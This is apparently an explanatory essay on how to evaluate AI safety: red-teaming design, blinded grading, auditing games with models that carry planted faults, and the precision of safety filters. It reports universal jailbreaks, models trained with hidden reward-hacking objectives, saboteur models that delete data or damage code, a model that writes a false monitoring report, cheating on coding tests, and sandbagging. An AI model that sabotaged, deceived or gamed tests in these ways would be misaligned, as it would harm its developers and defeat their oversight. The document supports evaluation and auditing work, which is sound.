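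Public red-teaming events bring in people a developer would not think to hire. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three such events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). They found that most red teaming of generative AI follows the same four steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to provoke undesirable behaviour, and use the evidence to correct the model and test later models.

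Singh and colleagues object that this pattern lets the public judge only systems that a company has already built, with no direct influence on those still in development. They do value the events as education, because participants learn how the models fail. They also want red teams to examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it, as military and security red teams often do. Such a team might ask whether a tester's warning would reach anyone with the power to delay a launch. The study's interviews and observations are good evidence of how practitioners understand their work, but they cannot establish whether a public event finds more flaws than a small group of experts.

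### Access and time

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: an early model without safeguards, a later one with some of them, a nearly finished system with most of them, and the released product. Testing without safeguards shows what the model could do if they failed, but the findings may be out of date by launch. Only the released product fully represents what users encounter, but they are already using it by the time it is tested. A report therefore has to name the version tested. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early versions and the final candidates for launch.

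Some teams get more access than any real attacker would have. The four organisations that tested GPT-5.6 could read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations, and could see the safety classifiers' verdicts while they worked. This access helps a team find more weaknesses in a month, but it makes the time they needed a poor guide to how long an ordinary attacker would take. The organisers should remove the classifiers' verdicts from the records before grading, because they would show graders an answer before they had made their own judgement.

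The amount of time a red team has matters at least as much, because repeated attempts can make a rare failure likely. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures for ten and a hundred attempts would be 38% and 99%. The much lower figure at a hundred suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others.

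A claim that a red team "rarely succeeded" is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a comparison by the testing company Gray Swan that holds this number fixed. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. For human teams, the equivalent measure is hours worked. OpenAI reported that over 400 outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours on GPT-5, an average of about 12 hours each.

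The organisers should set the red team's hours in advance so that nobody ends the search early because the model seems safe. They should also leave earlier safety scores out of the team's instructions.

### Grading the attempts

The team also has to define success before its first attempt. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning ways around the safeguards that work on many prohibited requests. A candidate had to produce prohibited output on several examples, judged with separate rubrics for biology and cybersecurity, before OpenAI tested it on longer tasks. A team should also say how often an attempt has to work. An answer that appears once in 50 repetitions is still a finding, but it calls for a different response from one that appears every time.

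Red teamers commonly grade their own attempts, at least at first. Ahmad and colleagues say that red teamers write prompts and evaluate the outputs, often assigning a risk level. OpenAI then decides which examples fall under its policies and whether they break them. Neither the red teamers nor OpenAI are blinded, and both may have an interest in the verdict.

A red teamer who has spent six hours trying to get a dangerous answer wants to count the last one as a success, and because she knows exactly what she was looking for, she may read a vague reply as the missing piece. A colleague at the developer may be tempted to excuse an answer that is harmful. In the GPT-5 evaluations, an automated grader rated one of the new models significantly worse than GPT-4o on a category of sexual content. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the outputs by hand and judged the violations to be of low severity. After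 a test of GPT-5.2 with images related to self-harm, OpenAI examined the failures, attributed some to grader errors and concluded that the model met its launch requirements. The researchers may have been right both times, but such a review is selective unless it also covers a sample of passes.

The alternative is to treat the red teamer's verdict as a claim and have blinded graders judge the same conversations. An organiser who is not grading collects every logged attempt, including those the team considered failures. He prepares the batch as for any blinded labelling, but also removes the team's name, comments and severity ratings, and mixes in harmless conversations about similar subjects. If the batch contained only claimed successes, the graders would know that someone had judged every item unsafe.

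Graders can often tell from a request that someone was trying to provoke the model. Including many failed attempts, in which the model answered harmlessly, keeps graders from inferring the verdict from the request alone. Harmless conversations show how often graders raise false alarms. Some of these conversations should sound worrying, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

In an invented example, a team claims 60 successes and logs another 600 attempts as failures. The organiser sends graders all 60 claims, a random 60 of the failures and 60 harmless conversations. The graders mark 42 of the claims, 6 of the failures and 3 of the harmless conversations as unsafe. The 3 harmless conversations give a false alarm rate of 5%, so perhaps one of the 42 confirmed successes is a mistake. The graders also marked 10% of the sampled failures unsafe, 5 points more than false alarms would explain.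 Across all 600, that would be about 30 successes that the team missed, although counts as small as 6 and 3 could easily differ by chance.

Blinded graders may miss the significance of an answer. A list of temperatures that seems harmless to a layperson may be the last detail a chemist needs. Sequential unmasking helps here too. Once graders have locked in a first verdict, they can read a short statement from the red teamer about what the answer supplies. The statement should not mention the model or how hard the attempt was. Some graders also need the relevant expertise. When experts are scarce, two red teams can grade each other's unlabelled attempts. This doesn't work if the teams are competing for a prize, because each would gain by rejecting the other's claims.

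### Twenty-five red teamers and two unnamed models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an exercise that kept the models' names from the red teamers. OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security, and asked them to test how useful gpt-5-thinking would be to someone planning a violent attack. Their interface returned two answers to each message, one from gpt-5-thinking and one from its predecessor, o3. The red teamers compared the answers throughout each conversation and wrote a detailed assessment at the end.

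After OpenAI had normalised the ratings by conversation and by user, gpt-5-thinking was the safer model in 65.1% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 63.7% to 66.5%). OpenAI calls the effect large, citing a Cohen's h of 0.61. Cohen's h measures the distance between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

OpenAI's figure compares 65.1% with o3's 34.9%. But the two win rates have to add up to 100%, so this counts the same advantage twice. Compared with the 50% that equally safe models would score, Cohen's h is 0.31, which is between the usual values for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5).

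The interval also looks too narrow. Its width would fit about 4,450 independent ratings, or nearly 180 per person, but ratings by the same person are unlikely to be independent. If the individual red teamers' win rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the interval would run from about 61% to 69%, which would still clearly favour gpt-5-thinking.

The red teamers may have been able to tell the models apart. OpenAI attributes the result partly to differences in detail between the answers and partly to the new model's training in "safe completions", which aims for an answer that is as helpful as safety allows instead of a flat refusal. o3 was already public, so a regular user might have recognised how it refused. In its description of the exercise, OpenAI doesn't mention testing whether the red teamers could guess which model was which.

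The red teamers were also rating answers to their own prompts. This matters less in a comparison than in a count of successes, because a red teamer who exaggerates her success has no reason to exaggerate more for one unnamed model than for the other. But the win rate doesn't measure how often either model gave dangerous help. A model can be rated safer in 65% of comparisons even if both models' answers are harmless, or both are alarming. OpenAI could have learned more by having a second group of experts label each answer in the stored pairs separately, with some harmless conversations mixed in.

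The design does not seem to have become standard, even at OpenAI. The GPT-5.6 card describes outside red teamers searching for universal jailbreaks, but no blind comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers two voice models, reports three rounds of testing by internal and external red teamers, starting before any safety training. OpenAI used the early findings to decide which problems to work on, and says later rounds confirmed the fixes. The card does not give the number of testers, attempts or failures, or mention any comparison with unnamed models.

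### Who may publish

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the developer to decide what to include. The GPT-5 card, for example, says that two outside groups spent two weeks testing ChatGPT's connections to other services and reported 47 findings, of which OpenAI identified 10 as notable. It does not explain why the other 37 were not considered notable. They may have been duplicates or trivial, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's judgement.

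Developers sometimes publish unwelcome results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific problems before launch, but it also reports in the model's card that the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones. For the four private organisations, OpenAI reports in the same card only that it mitigated all their findings, and a reader who saw just that statement would get a much more favourable impression.

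Rival companies can also test each other. In 2025 Anthropic published an evaluation of its own and OpenAI's models, and reported concerning behaviour from all of them in simulated environments. A competitor has less reason to be lenient, but it has its own interest in the results, which readers should take into account.

A red team should settle its right to publish before it sees the system. The developer has a legitimate reason to withhold some details, because a published flaw can help attackers until someone fixes it. The contract can let the developer delay publication for a fixed period and remove instructions that would make an attack easier, while leaving the team in control of its verdicts and totals. Ahmad and colleagues list the versions tested, the dates, the subject areas and the testers' backgrounds among the details a developer might disclose. The team should also report the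 hours worked, the number of attempts, the definition of success, what the graders knew, and how many claims they rejected. Outsiders can also test systems as embedded assessors or through bug bounties, which have their own disclosure rules.

### Reassurance without measurement

In the title of a 2024 paper, Feffer and colleagues raised the best-known criticism of red teaming, asking whether it is a "silver bullet or security theater". A developer announces that hundreds of experts spent thousands of hours attacking its model, and the public infers that the model is safe, but nobody said beforehand what result would count as failing. If the team finds flaws, the developer cites the fixes as evidence of safety, and if it finds none, the developer cites that instead. The exercise does not measure whether the model is safe, because the developer would treat either result as reassuring.

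Ahmad and colleagues accept part of this. They cite the paper, say that red teaming on its own is not a panacea, and call for outsiders to set thresholds and for accountability for the risks that red teaming uncovers. The GPT-Live card supports the criticism because it gives no counts, so a reader cannot tell how thorough the search was.

Red teaming is usually defended as a way to find failures, not to estimate how often they occur. One verified failure proves that a safeguard can fail, even if the prompt is unrepresentative. OpenAI could act on the UK AI Security Institute's findings without knowing how many users would discover the same flaws. Estimating frequency requires a sample of ordinary use. OpenAI did this separately for GPT-5.6 Sol by having it answer past ChatGPT conversations, and an automated grader found harassment violations in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. A red team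 that succeeds in 30 of 500 attempts has a success rate of 6%, but that rate depends on the team and its methods as much as on the model. OpenAI similarly warns in the Astra card that its difficult test cases do not show how frequently the tested behaviour occurs in typical use.

This is a good defence of the failures that red teams find, but it does not help the developers who want to rely on a red team finding none. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's public evidence, concludes that one important risk finding depends mostly on what the model failed to do. Anthropic had judged that the model could not replace the specialised expertise needed to make a novel chemical or biological weapon, mainly because it lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas in red teaming. Poor performance with capable experts is some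 evidence of a real limit, but that evidence is only as strong as the team's ability to draw out the model's best performance. Organisers can test this ability by giving the team models built with hidden faults, or by comparing what two teams find in the same system.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two red teams that search the same system independently make it possible to estimate its total number of flaws by capture-recapture. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For example, if team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 10 are common to both, the teams together know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws.

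Team A found 10 of team B's 15 flaws, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the flaws that exist, its 20 imply a total of 30:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

About five flaws therefore remain unknown. This estimate is rough even if all its assumptions hold, because the 95% interval for the total number of flaws runs from the 25 already known to about 36.

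One of those assumptions, that all flaws are equally easy to find, is unlikely to hold in practice. Both teams will tend to find the obvious flaws, so their lists will overlap heavily even if they have missed many others, and the formula's estimate will be too low. Suppose the system has 15 easy flaws and 60 hard ones. Each team finds 80% of the easy flaws, or 12. Team A also finds 8 of the hard ones and team B finds 3. If the teams work independently, we would expect them to share 9.6 easy flaws and 0.4 hard ones, or 10 in all. As before, the teams find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common, and the estimate is 30. But the system has 75 flaws, and the teams have missed 50 of them.

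Teams that share training, tools or a long history with the same developer make the problem worse, because they will miss the same flaws. The estimate is best read as a minimum, though some mistakes push it upwards. If the organisers assign medical questions to one team and legal questions to the other, the lists will hardly overlap and the formula will give far too high a total. The total will also be too high if the two teams describe one flaw in different words and nobody notices. Counting 5 matches instead of 10 doubles the estimate to 60. Whoever matches the lists should therefore follow a written rule for when two reports describe the same flaw, and should not know which total the developer hopes for.

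Both teams also have to test the same frozen version. OpenAI improved GPT-5.6's safeguards while the outside teams were still working. That is sensible if the aim is to fix as much as possible before launch, but a team that starts in the third week cannot find a flaw that was fixed in the second. A developer that wants both the fixes and an estimate can apply the fixes to one copy and leave the teams' copy unchanged.

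## Testing auditors on models with planted faults

Capture-recapture estimates how many flaws two red teams have missed, but nobody can check the estimate, because nobody knows how many flaws the system has. An audit that finds nothing has the same weakness, since its report will look the same whether the model is sound or the auditor overlooked a fault.

In a blind auditing game, the organisers prepare a set of models and plant faults in some of them. A team of auditors investigates the models without knowing which are faulty and records its answers. Because the organisers know which models are faulty, they can check those answers and measure how well the auditors and their methods perform, which an ordinary audit cannot do.

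### Setting up the game

The preparing team gives each model a neutral name and keeps its training records away from the investigators. The sound models need about as much preparation as the faulty ones, because if only the faulty models have had extra training, investigators can succeed by noticing which models someone has altered. That skill would help little in a real audit, where the developer has altered every new version.

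Auditors should not know how many models are faulty, because someone who knows that three of the five have faults can work out the last verdicts from the first ones. For each model, they should record a verdict, the probability that it is faulty, a description of the fault and the passages that show it. Without the description, an auditor who flags a faulty model because of a harmless quirk would get full credit. The person who compares the descriptions with the answer key has to know the fault, but doesn't need to know which team wrote a report or which tools the team used.

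*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a paired version, in which investigators get two similar models and have to say which one is compromised. Auditors then don't have to decide how suspicious a model must look before they raise an alarm. Suppose an auditor's suspicion scores average 0 for sound models and 2 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Judging models one at a time, the auditor catches 84% of the faulty ones with a threshold of 1, but only 69% with a threshold of 1.5. Given pairs, the auditor picks the model with the higher score and is right 92% of the time. But a paired test cannot measure false alarms, because one of the two models is always faulty.

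### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known game is in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). It involved reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training and are supposed to imitate human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then planted a hidden objective in a model, which was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting such errors. For example, the model would add chocolate to an omelette recipe and give a vague culinary reason when asked why.

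Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three of them received a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, the researchers told each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to explain the cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data answered correctly.

The teams chatted with the model and listed its quirks, asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), and tried prompts that might make it reveal something by accident. Some used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into "features" that people can try to interpret. Teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' errors. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in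 90 minutes by searching through features.

Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate between 19% and 99%. On its own, the failure of the team without data is weak evidence that access to the data mattered. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, the chance that it would be the team without data was one in four. The stronger evidence is that the successful teams found the answer in the data. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and notes that a small set of documents may not explain the faults of a real model.

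The game also included no fault-free model, and the teams knew that something was wrong with theirs. It therefore tested whether they could diagnose a fault, but not whether they would have noticed one in a routine audit or wrongly reported one in a fault-free model.

### When the investigator knows the answer

After the game, the researchers studied a range of auditing techniques on the same model, including some that no team had used. By then they knew what the model was hiding. If an informed researcher finds a hidden objective, the method's output must have contained the evidence, but someone who did not know the objective might have overlooked it. A blinded team's success shows that its method can uncover an objective that the team did not already know.

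The difference between an informed researcher and a blinded auditor can be large. Suppose a tool produces 50 leads, one of which points to the fault, and each lead takes ten minutes to check. A researcher who knows the fault recognises the right lead immediately. A blinded auditor with two hours can check 12 leads and has a 24% chance of reaching the right one.

Informed tests can still rule out explanations. The fastest team had looked for features that activated when the model read a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours. Its success suggested that the sparse autoencoder could extract knowledge that the model did not reveal. The researchers then used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and found the revealing training data equally well. So that team had not needed to look inside the model. The comparison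 is reasonably fair, because people who did not know the answer had written the query.

Anthropic also describes a case where the sparse autoencoder did better than semantic search. Searching with the chocolate omelette recipe found only other recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward models' errors. The people who noticed these among the cooking features knew what they were looking for, so a blinded team might not have noticed them. But the researchers also switched these features on and off and found that they caused the model to add chocolate, a result that doesn't depend on whether the researchers were blinded.

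Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built an openly available version of the model and found a feature that was active when the model exploited the errors. They did not run an auditing game, so they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped an auditing team. In ordinary text, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so a blinded auditor might well have dismissed it. Two prompting methods had revealed information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but they almost never worked on the new version. A method that reveals a planted fault in one model may therefore fail even on a close copy.

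### Three saboteurs and two benign models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model would detect one that was trying to harm the company. The game included two benign models and three saboteurs, which did things like deleting data or making damaging changes to code when they worked on Anthropic's projects. The saboteurs were "overt", meaning that the researchers had not trained them to evade an audit.

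Petri, an automated agent that holds test conversations with a model and scores them, audited all five models using the settings of a real audit. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the study and has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

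For a benign model, a probability of sabotage below 50% counts as a correct verdict in the game, even if the auditor found something wrong. One benign model had written a false and misleading report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. Treutlein and colleagues say that auditors would have followed up such red flags in a real audit. An organisation that delays a launch whenever the auditor's probability of sabotage exceeds, say, 20% could have had a false alarm here.

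Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. Bowman identified the other two by reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

### How the average hid the evidence

Petri's scores and summaries of single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was obscured when Petri combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of erratic misbehaviour. The benign models behaved erratically too, so their averages looked much like those of the two subtler saboteurs.

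Invented numbers show how easily this happens. Suppose 2,100 transcripts from one model have an average score of 3 for concerning behaviour, with a standard deviation of 2. In a second model, 20 of the transcripts contain clear sabotage and score 9 instead of 3. They raise the second model's average by

20 × (9 − 3) / 2,100 = 0.06

The standard error of the difference between two such averages is 2 × √(2 / 2,100), which is also 0.06. Nobody could therefore distinguish the saboteur's average from ordinary variation. But an auditor who sorts the transcripts by score and reads the top 50 will probably see nearly all 20. Bowman found many of his incriminating examples by reading the transcripts that scored highest for bizarre behaviour.

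An audit plan should require auditors to read a fixed number of the highest-scoring transcripts from every model and to report the number of confirmed incidents beside the average score. If the number of transcripts varies between models, auditors will read more from the models they already suspect and so find more incidents in them.

The choice of comparison also matters. The benign models, like the saboteurs, scored significantly worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the version Anthropic had released, so an agent that used the released version as its standard might have flagged all five models. Treutlein and colleagues point out that if the benign models had behaved as well as the released version, scores alone would have exposed every saboteur.

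### What five models can show

Bowman's perfect score is compatible with an audit that misses most saboteurs. Let p be the detection rate, the probability that the audit catches a given saboteur. If the verdicts are independent, the probability of catching all three is p³. That is 73% for a detection rate of 90%, and still 12.5% for a detection rate of 50%. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which three catches out of three would happen only 5% of the time:

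p³ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/3) = 0.37

With any lower detection rate, the observed result would be even less likely. The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate q, the probability that the audit condemns a given benign model. The probability of no false alarms in two benign models is (1 − q)², so

(1 − q)² = 0.05, so q = 1 − √0.05 = 0.78

Taken separately, the results are consistent with a detection rate as low as 37% or a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. An auditor with both rates is much less plausible, because it would classify all five models correctly only 0.25% of the time. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation. Coin tosses would get all five right once in 32 attempts, and a guesser who knew that exactly three were saboteurs would do so once in ten.

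More models would narrow the bounds considerably:

| Models of one kind, with no errors | If all are faulty: detection rate at least | If all are sound: false-alarm rate at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

For larger numbers, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of models.

These bounds affect how much passing an audit lowers the chance that a model is faulty. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 new models are faulty and the audit has a false-alarm rate of 10%, so 855 of the 950 sound models pass. If the audit detects 90% of faulty models, only 5 of them pass, and the chance that a model is faulty falls from 5% before the audit to 0.6% after it passes. If the audit detects 37%, about 32 pass and the chance falls only to 3.6%.

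The table's figures hold only if the models are independent examples of the faults an auditor might meet. But the five models in this game shared a common origin, and one person judged them all. Even if an audit caught all 29 close copies of one saboteur, that would be little evidence that it could catch a different kind.

### Auditors that can play again

At Bowman's pace, one person could judge 29 faulty and 29 sound models in about 23 hours. Finding suitable models and auditors is harder. Once organisers reveal the answer to a game, its human players cannot play it again, so they cannot compare two tools on the same model or repeat the audit to check whether a result was luck. Each new round needs new faults or new people, and few people are qualified.

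Auditing agents, which are language models with tools for questioning or examining another model, avoid this problem because each run can start without any memory of earlier ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used such an agent to test auditing tools on 56 models with planted faults. The models cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, with four models for each, built in different ways.

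The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of a run it submitted ten predictions, and an LLM judge checked whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Some of the overall success rates were:

| The agent's tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best of the tools in which a second model writes varied prompts | 58.0% |
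| Chat and a set of transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Each figure comes from 896 runs, which would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the runs were independent. But the runs cover only 14 behaviours, some of which the agent found almost every time and others almost never. If success rates have a standard deviation of 35 points across behaviours, the margin for a new set of behaviours is about 20 points. Comparisons between tools are more precise because every tool was tested on the same models.

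Tools with similar overall success rates can also differ in which faults they help find. The agent with Petri's transcripts did slightly worse overall than the agent with chat alone, but it identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the chat-only agent. It identified models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agent. An auditor who used both approaches might find more than with either alone.

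The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had built the model as on which tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer that had tested its tools only on the easiest group would have been far too confident in them.

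### Good evidence that the agent could not use

AuditBench also shows that an informed test can overstate a tool's usefulness. Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools without an agent by giving each tool's output to an LLM judge and asking whether the output contained information that would identify the planted behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to help the agent, which had to work out the behaviour for itself.

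For example, some models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, which are closely related to the fault, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault. The agent also left one of the prompting tools unused in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools could also mislead the agent. The honesty tool made models report faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

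Even in a blind game, knowledge of the answers can reach the auditor through the design of its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the models, covering six behaviours, by checking whether the output pointed to the known fault. One of their two examples of a successful tool comes from this group. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The other example is less affected by this problem because its behaviour was not among the six. Using a tool that had models write users' messages, the agent found that two models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other.

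Unlike people, agents can also lose their blinding during training. The AuditBench models and their behaviours are public, so the training data of later language models may include the answers. Organisers who want to reuse a game for years need to keep some of its models private.

### Rewarding auditors for finding faults

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. It also doesn't penalise an agent for submitting nine wrong predictions with a right one. Organisers could estimate how much of an agent's success is luck by having the judge compare each set of predictions with the answer key for a different behaviour. If general guesses such as "tells users what they want to hear" match the wrong key 10% of the time, a success rate of 35% overstates how often the agent identified the planted behaviour.

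False alarms become a more serious problem when developers train agents to audit. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that agents trained with two simple rewards learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. One reward depended on how concerning the agent's findings were, and the other on a yes-or-no result with models that had planted behaviours. A red teamer paid for each flaw has a similar incentive, though an agent can practise on thousands of models.

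Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. They also had to include models without planted behaviours to keep false alarms low, and these made up half of the training batch in their best version. The resulting agent, built on the small model Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6% on a measure of avoiding false positives. It mostly ran controlled experiments, varying the situation and comparing the responses. Agents trained with less effective rewards had instead tried to pressure models into confessing.

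### Planted faults and real ones

A high score in a game predicts success in real audits only if the planted faults resemble real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be easier to find, because training a model for one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal workings, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. The saboteurs that Bowman caught were also relatively easy to find, since each sometimes did something openly destructive. A model that did slightly worse work on certain projects might leave no incriminating transcript, and an auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks. Models that behave well whenever they detect a test would be even harder to catch. In the UK AI Security Institute's game on hidden capabilities, investigators had to disclose any exposure to the answers, according to *Auditing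 Games for Sandbagging* (2025). The Institute concluded in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* that current methods may not be enough to detect hidden capabilities reliably.

Real audits have since missed a serious problem. After security incidents involving its models, including Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had given it no warning of misalignment that severe. This does not contradict Bowman's result, which concerned models trained to sabotage the company. But Anthropic discovered the failure only because something went wrong after the audits, and developers cannot count on such incidents to reveal every fault their auditors miss.

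Developers can make the test more realistic by including models with planted faults in a real audit. The auditor would receive the new model and several altered versions of it, all under neutral names, and would not know how many were faulty. If the auditor missed a planted fault, a clean verdict on the new model would be weak evidence that it had no faults of that kind.

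## Measuring the false positives of a safety filter

A safety filter has to classify every message that users send, and nearly all of them are harmless. It can therefore be right about almost every message and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Reviews of those flags are also usually not blinded, because the reviewers know what the filter decided.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

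Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 messages, 100 of which are harmful. It flags 95% of the harmful messages and 0.4% of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,000 | 4,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 995,900 | 995,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Evaluators describe such results with three measures:

precision = harmful messages flagged / all messages flagged = 95 / 4,095 = 2.3%

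recall = harmful messages flagged / all harmful messages = 95 / 100 = 95%

false-positive rate = harmless messages flagged / all harmless messages = 4,000 / 999,900 = 0.4%

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, which is 0.4% here. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged messages that are harmless, which is 97.7%. A developer could cite the first figure and a critic the second, and both would be describing the filter accurately.

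Precision is this low because of the base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful, which is 1 in 10,000. Test sets usually have a much higher share. On a test set of 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless messages, the same filter would flag 9,500 of the harmful ones and 40 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99.6%. Its recall and false-positive rate would stay the same, provided the test messages resembled real ones. Precision on a test set is therefore a very poor guide to precision in use.

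All three measures also depend on how evaluators group risk levels and count abstentions. *Case as Judge* (2026), a study of content moderation, merges low, medium and high risk into a single "unsafe" class and counts an abstention as a miss for the item's class. A team that dropped abstentions on harmful items would report higher recall for the same system.

### Reviewing only what the filter flagged

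If reviewers correctly label all 4,095 messages the filter flagged, they will find the 95 harmful ones and measure its precision accurately. But they know the filter's verdict on every message, even if the team deletes the verdict column, because the batch contains only flagged messages. People's labels tend to move towards a machine's suggestions, as the experiment with GPT-4's suggested tags showed, and here every message comes with the same suggestion. The reviewers also have no ordinary messages for comparison, and a question about the lethal dose of a heart drug looks more sinister among messages from suspected poisoners than among fifty routine questions from nurses.

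Experience can strengthen this expectation. If most flags are right, reviewers learn that a flagged message is probably harmful and label doubtful cases as harmful. With a precision of 2.3%, they might learn the opposite and label a harmful message as harmless after seeing forty false alarms. Mixing in unflagged messages reduces both habits.

A review of flagged messages also cannot find false negatives, because the filter did not flag them. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), an audit of a social network's moderation, the service had a precision of 83.7% on a sample of posts it had labelled, but a recall of only 22.2% on a random sample of all posts. Reviewing only the labelled posts would have made the service seem to be working well.

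### A blinded sample of real traffic

To validate the filter in the example, the team freezes it, chooses a period and draws random samples of 1,000 of the 4,095 flagged messages and 3,000 of the 995,905 unflagged ones. A key holder shuffles both samples into one blinded batch that omits the filter's scores and decisions, and does not tell reviewers how many messages came from each sample.

Stored conversations can still reveal the filter's decision to labellers, because a blocked message is usually followed by a standard refusal. To prevent this, the team can either cut off every conversation at the point where the filter made its decision or run the filter in shadow mode, which records decisions without blocking anything. In shadow mode, flagged and unflagged messages both get an ordinary answer.

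Reviewers then label the batch independently, with blinded adjudication as for model outputs. After unblinding, the team weights the results back to real traffic. Each flagged message in the sample stands for 4,095 / 1,000 = 4.1 messages, and each unflagged one for 995,905 / 3,000 = 332:

estimated harmful messages = 4.1 × (harmful in flagged sample) + 332 × (harmful in unflagged sample)

If the reviewers find 23 harmful messages in the flagged sample, the filter caught about 94 in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 140. Without the weights, the estimated share of harmful traffic would be 23 out of 4,000, or 0.6%, nearly 60 times the true rate.

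The weights also multiply reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of harmless messages as harmful, they will mislabel 30 of the 3,000 unflagged ones, and the formula will add 9,960 to the estimated number of harmful messages the filter missed. A second reviewer should therefore check every message labelled "harmful", including those in the flagged sample, and should receive them mixed with messages that the first reviewers marked harmless.

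The false-positive rate is much easier to estimate than recall. The filter flagged 4,095 of a million messages, so the team knows before labelling any of them that the false-positive rate can hardly exceed 0.41%, even if every flag was a mistake.

### When no missed messages turn up

Suppose the reviewers find no harm in the 3,000 unflagged messages. By the rule used for audits with no errors, up to 3 / 3,000 = 0.1% of unflagged messages could still be harmful, with 95% confidence. That is 996 messages. If the filter caught 95, its recall could be as low as

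95 / (95 + 996) = 9%

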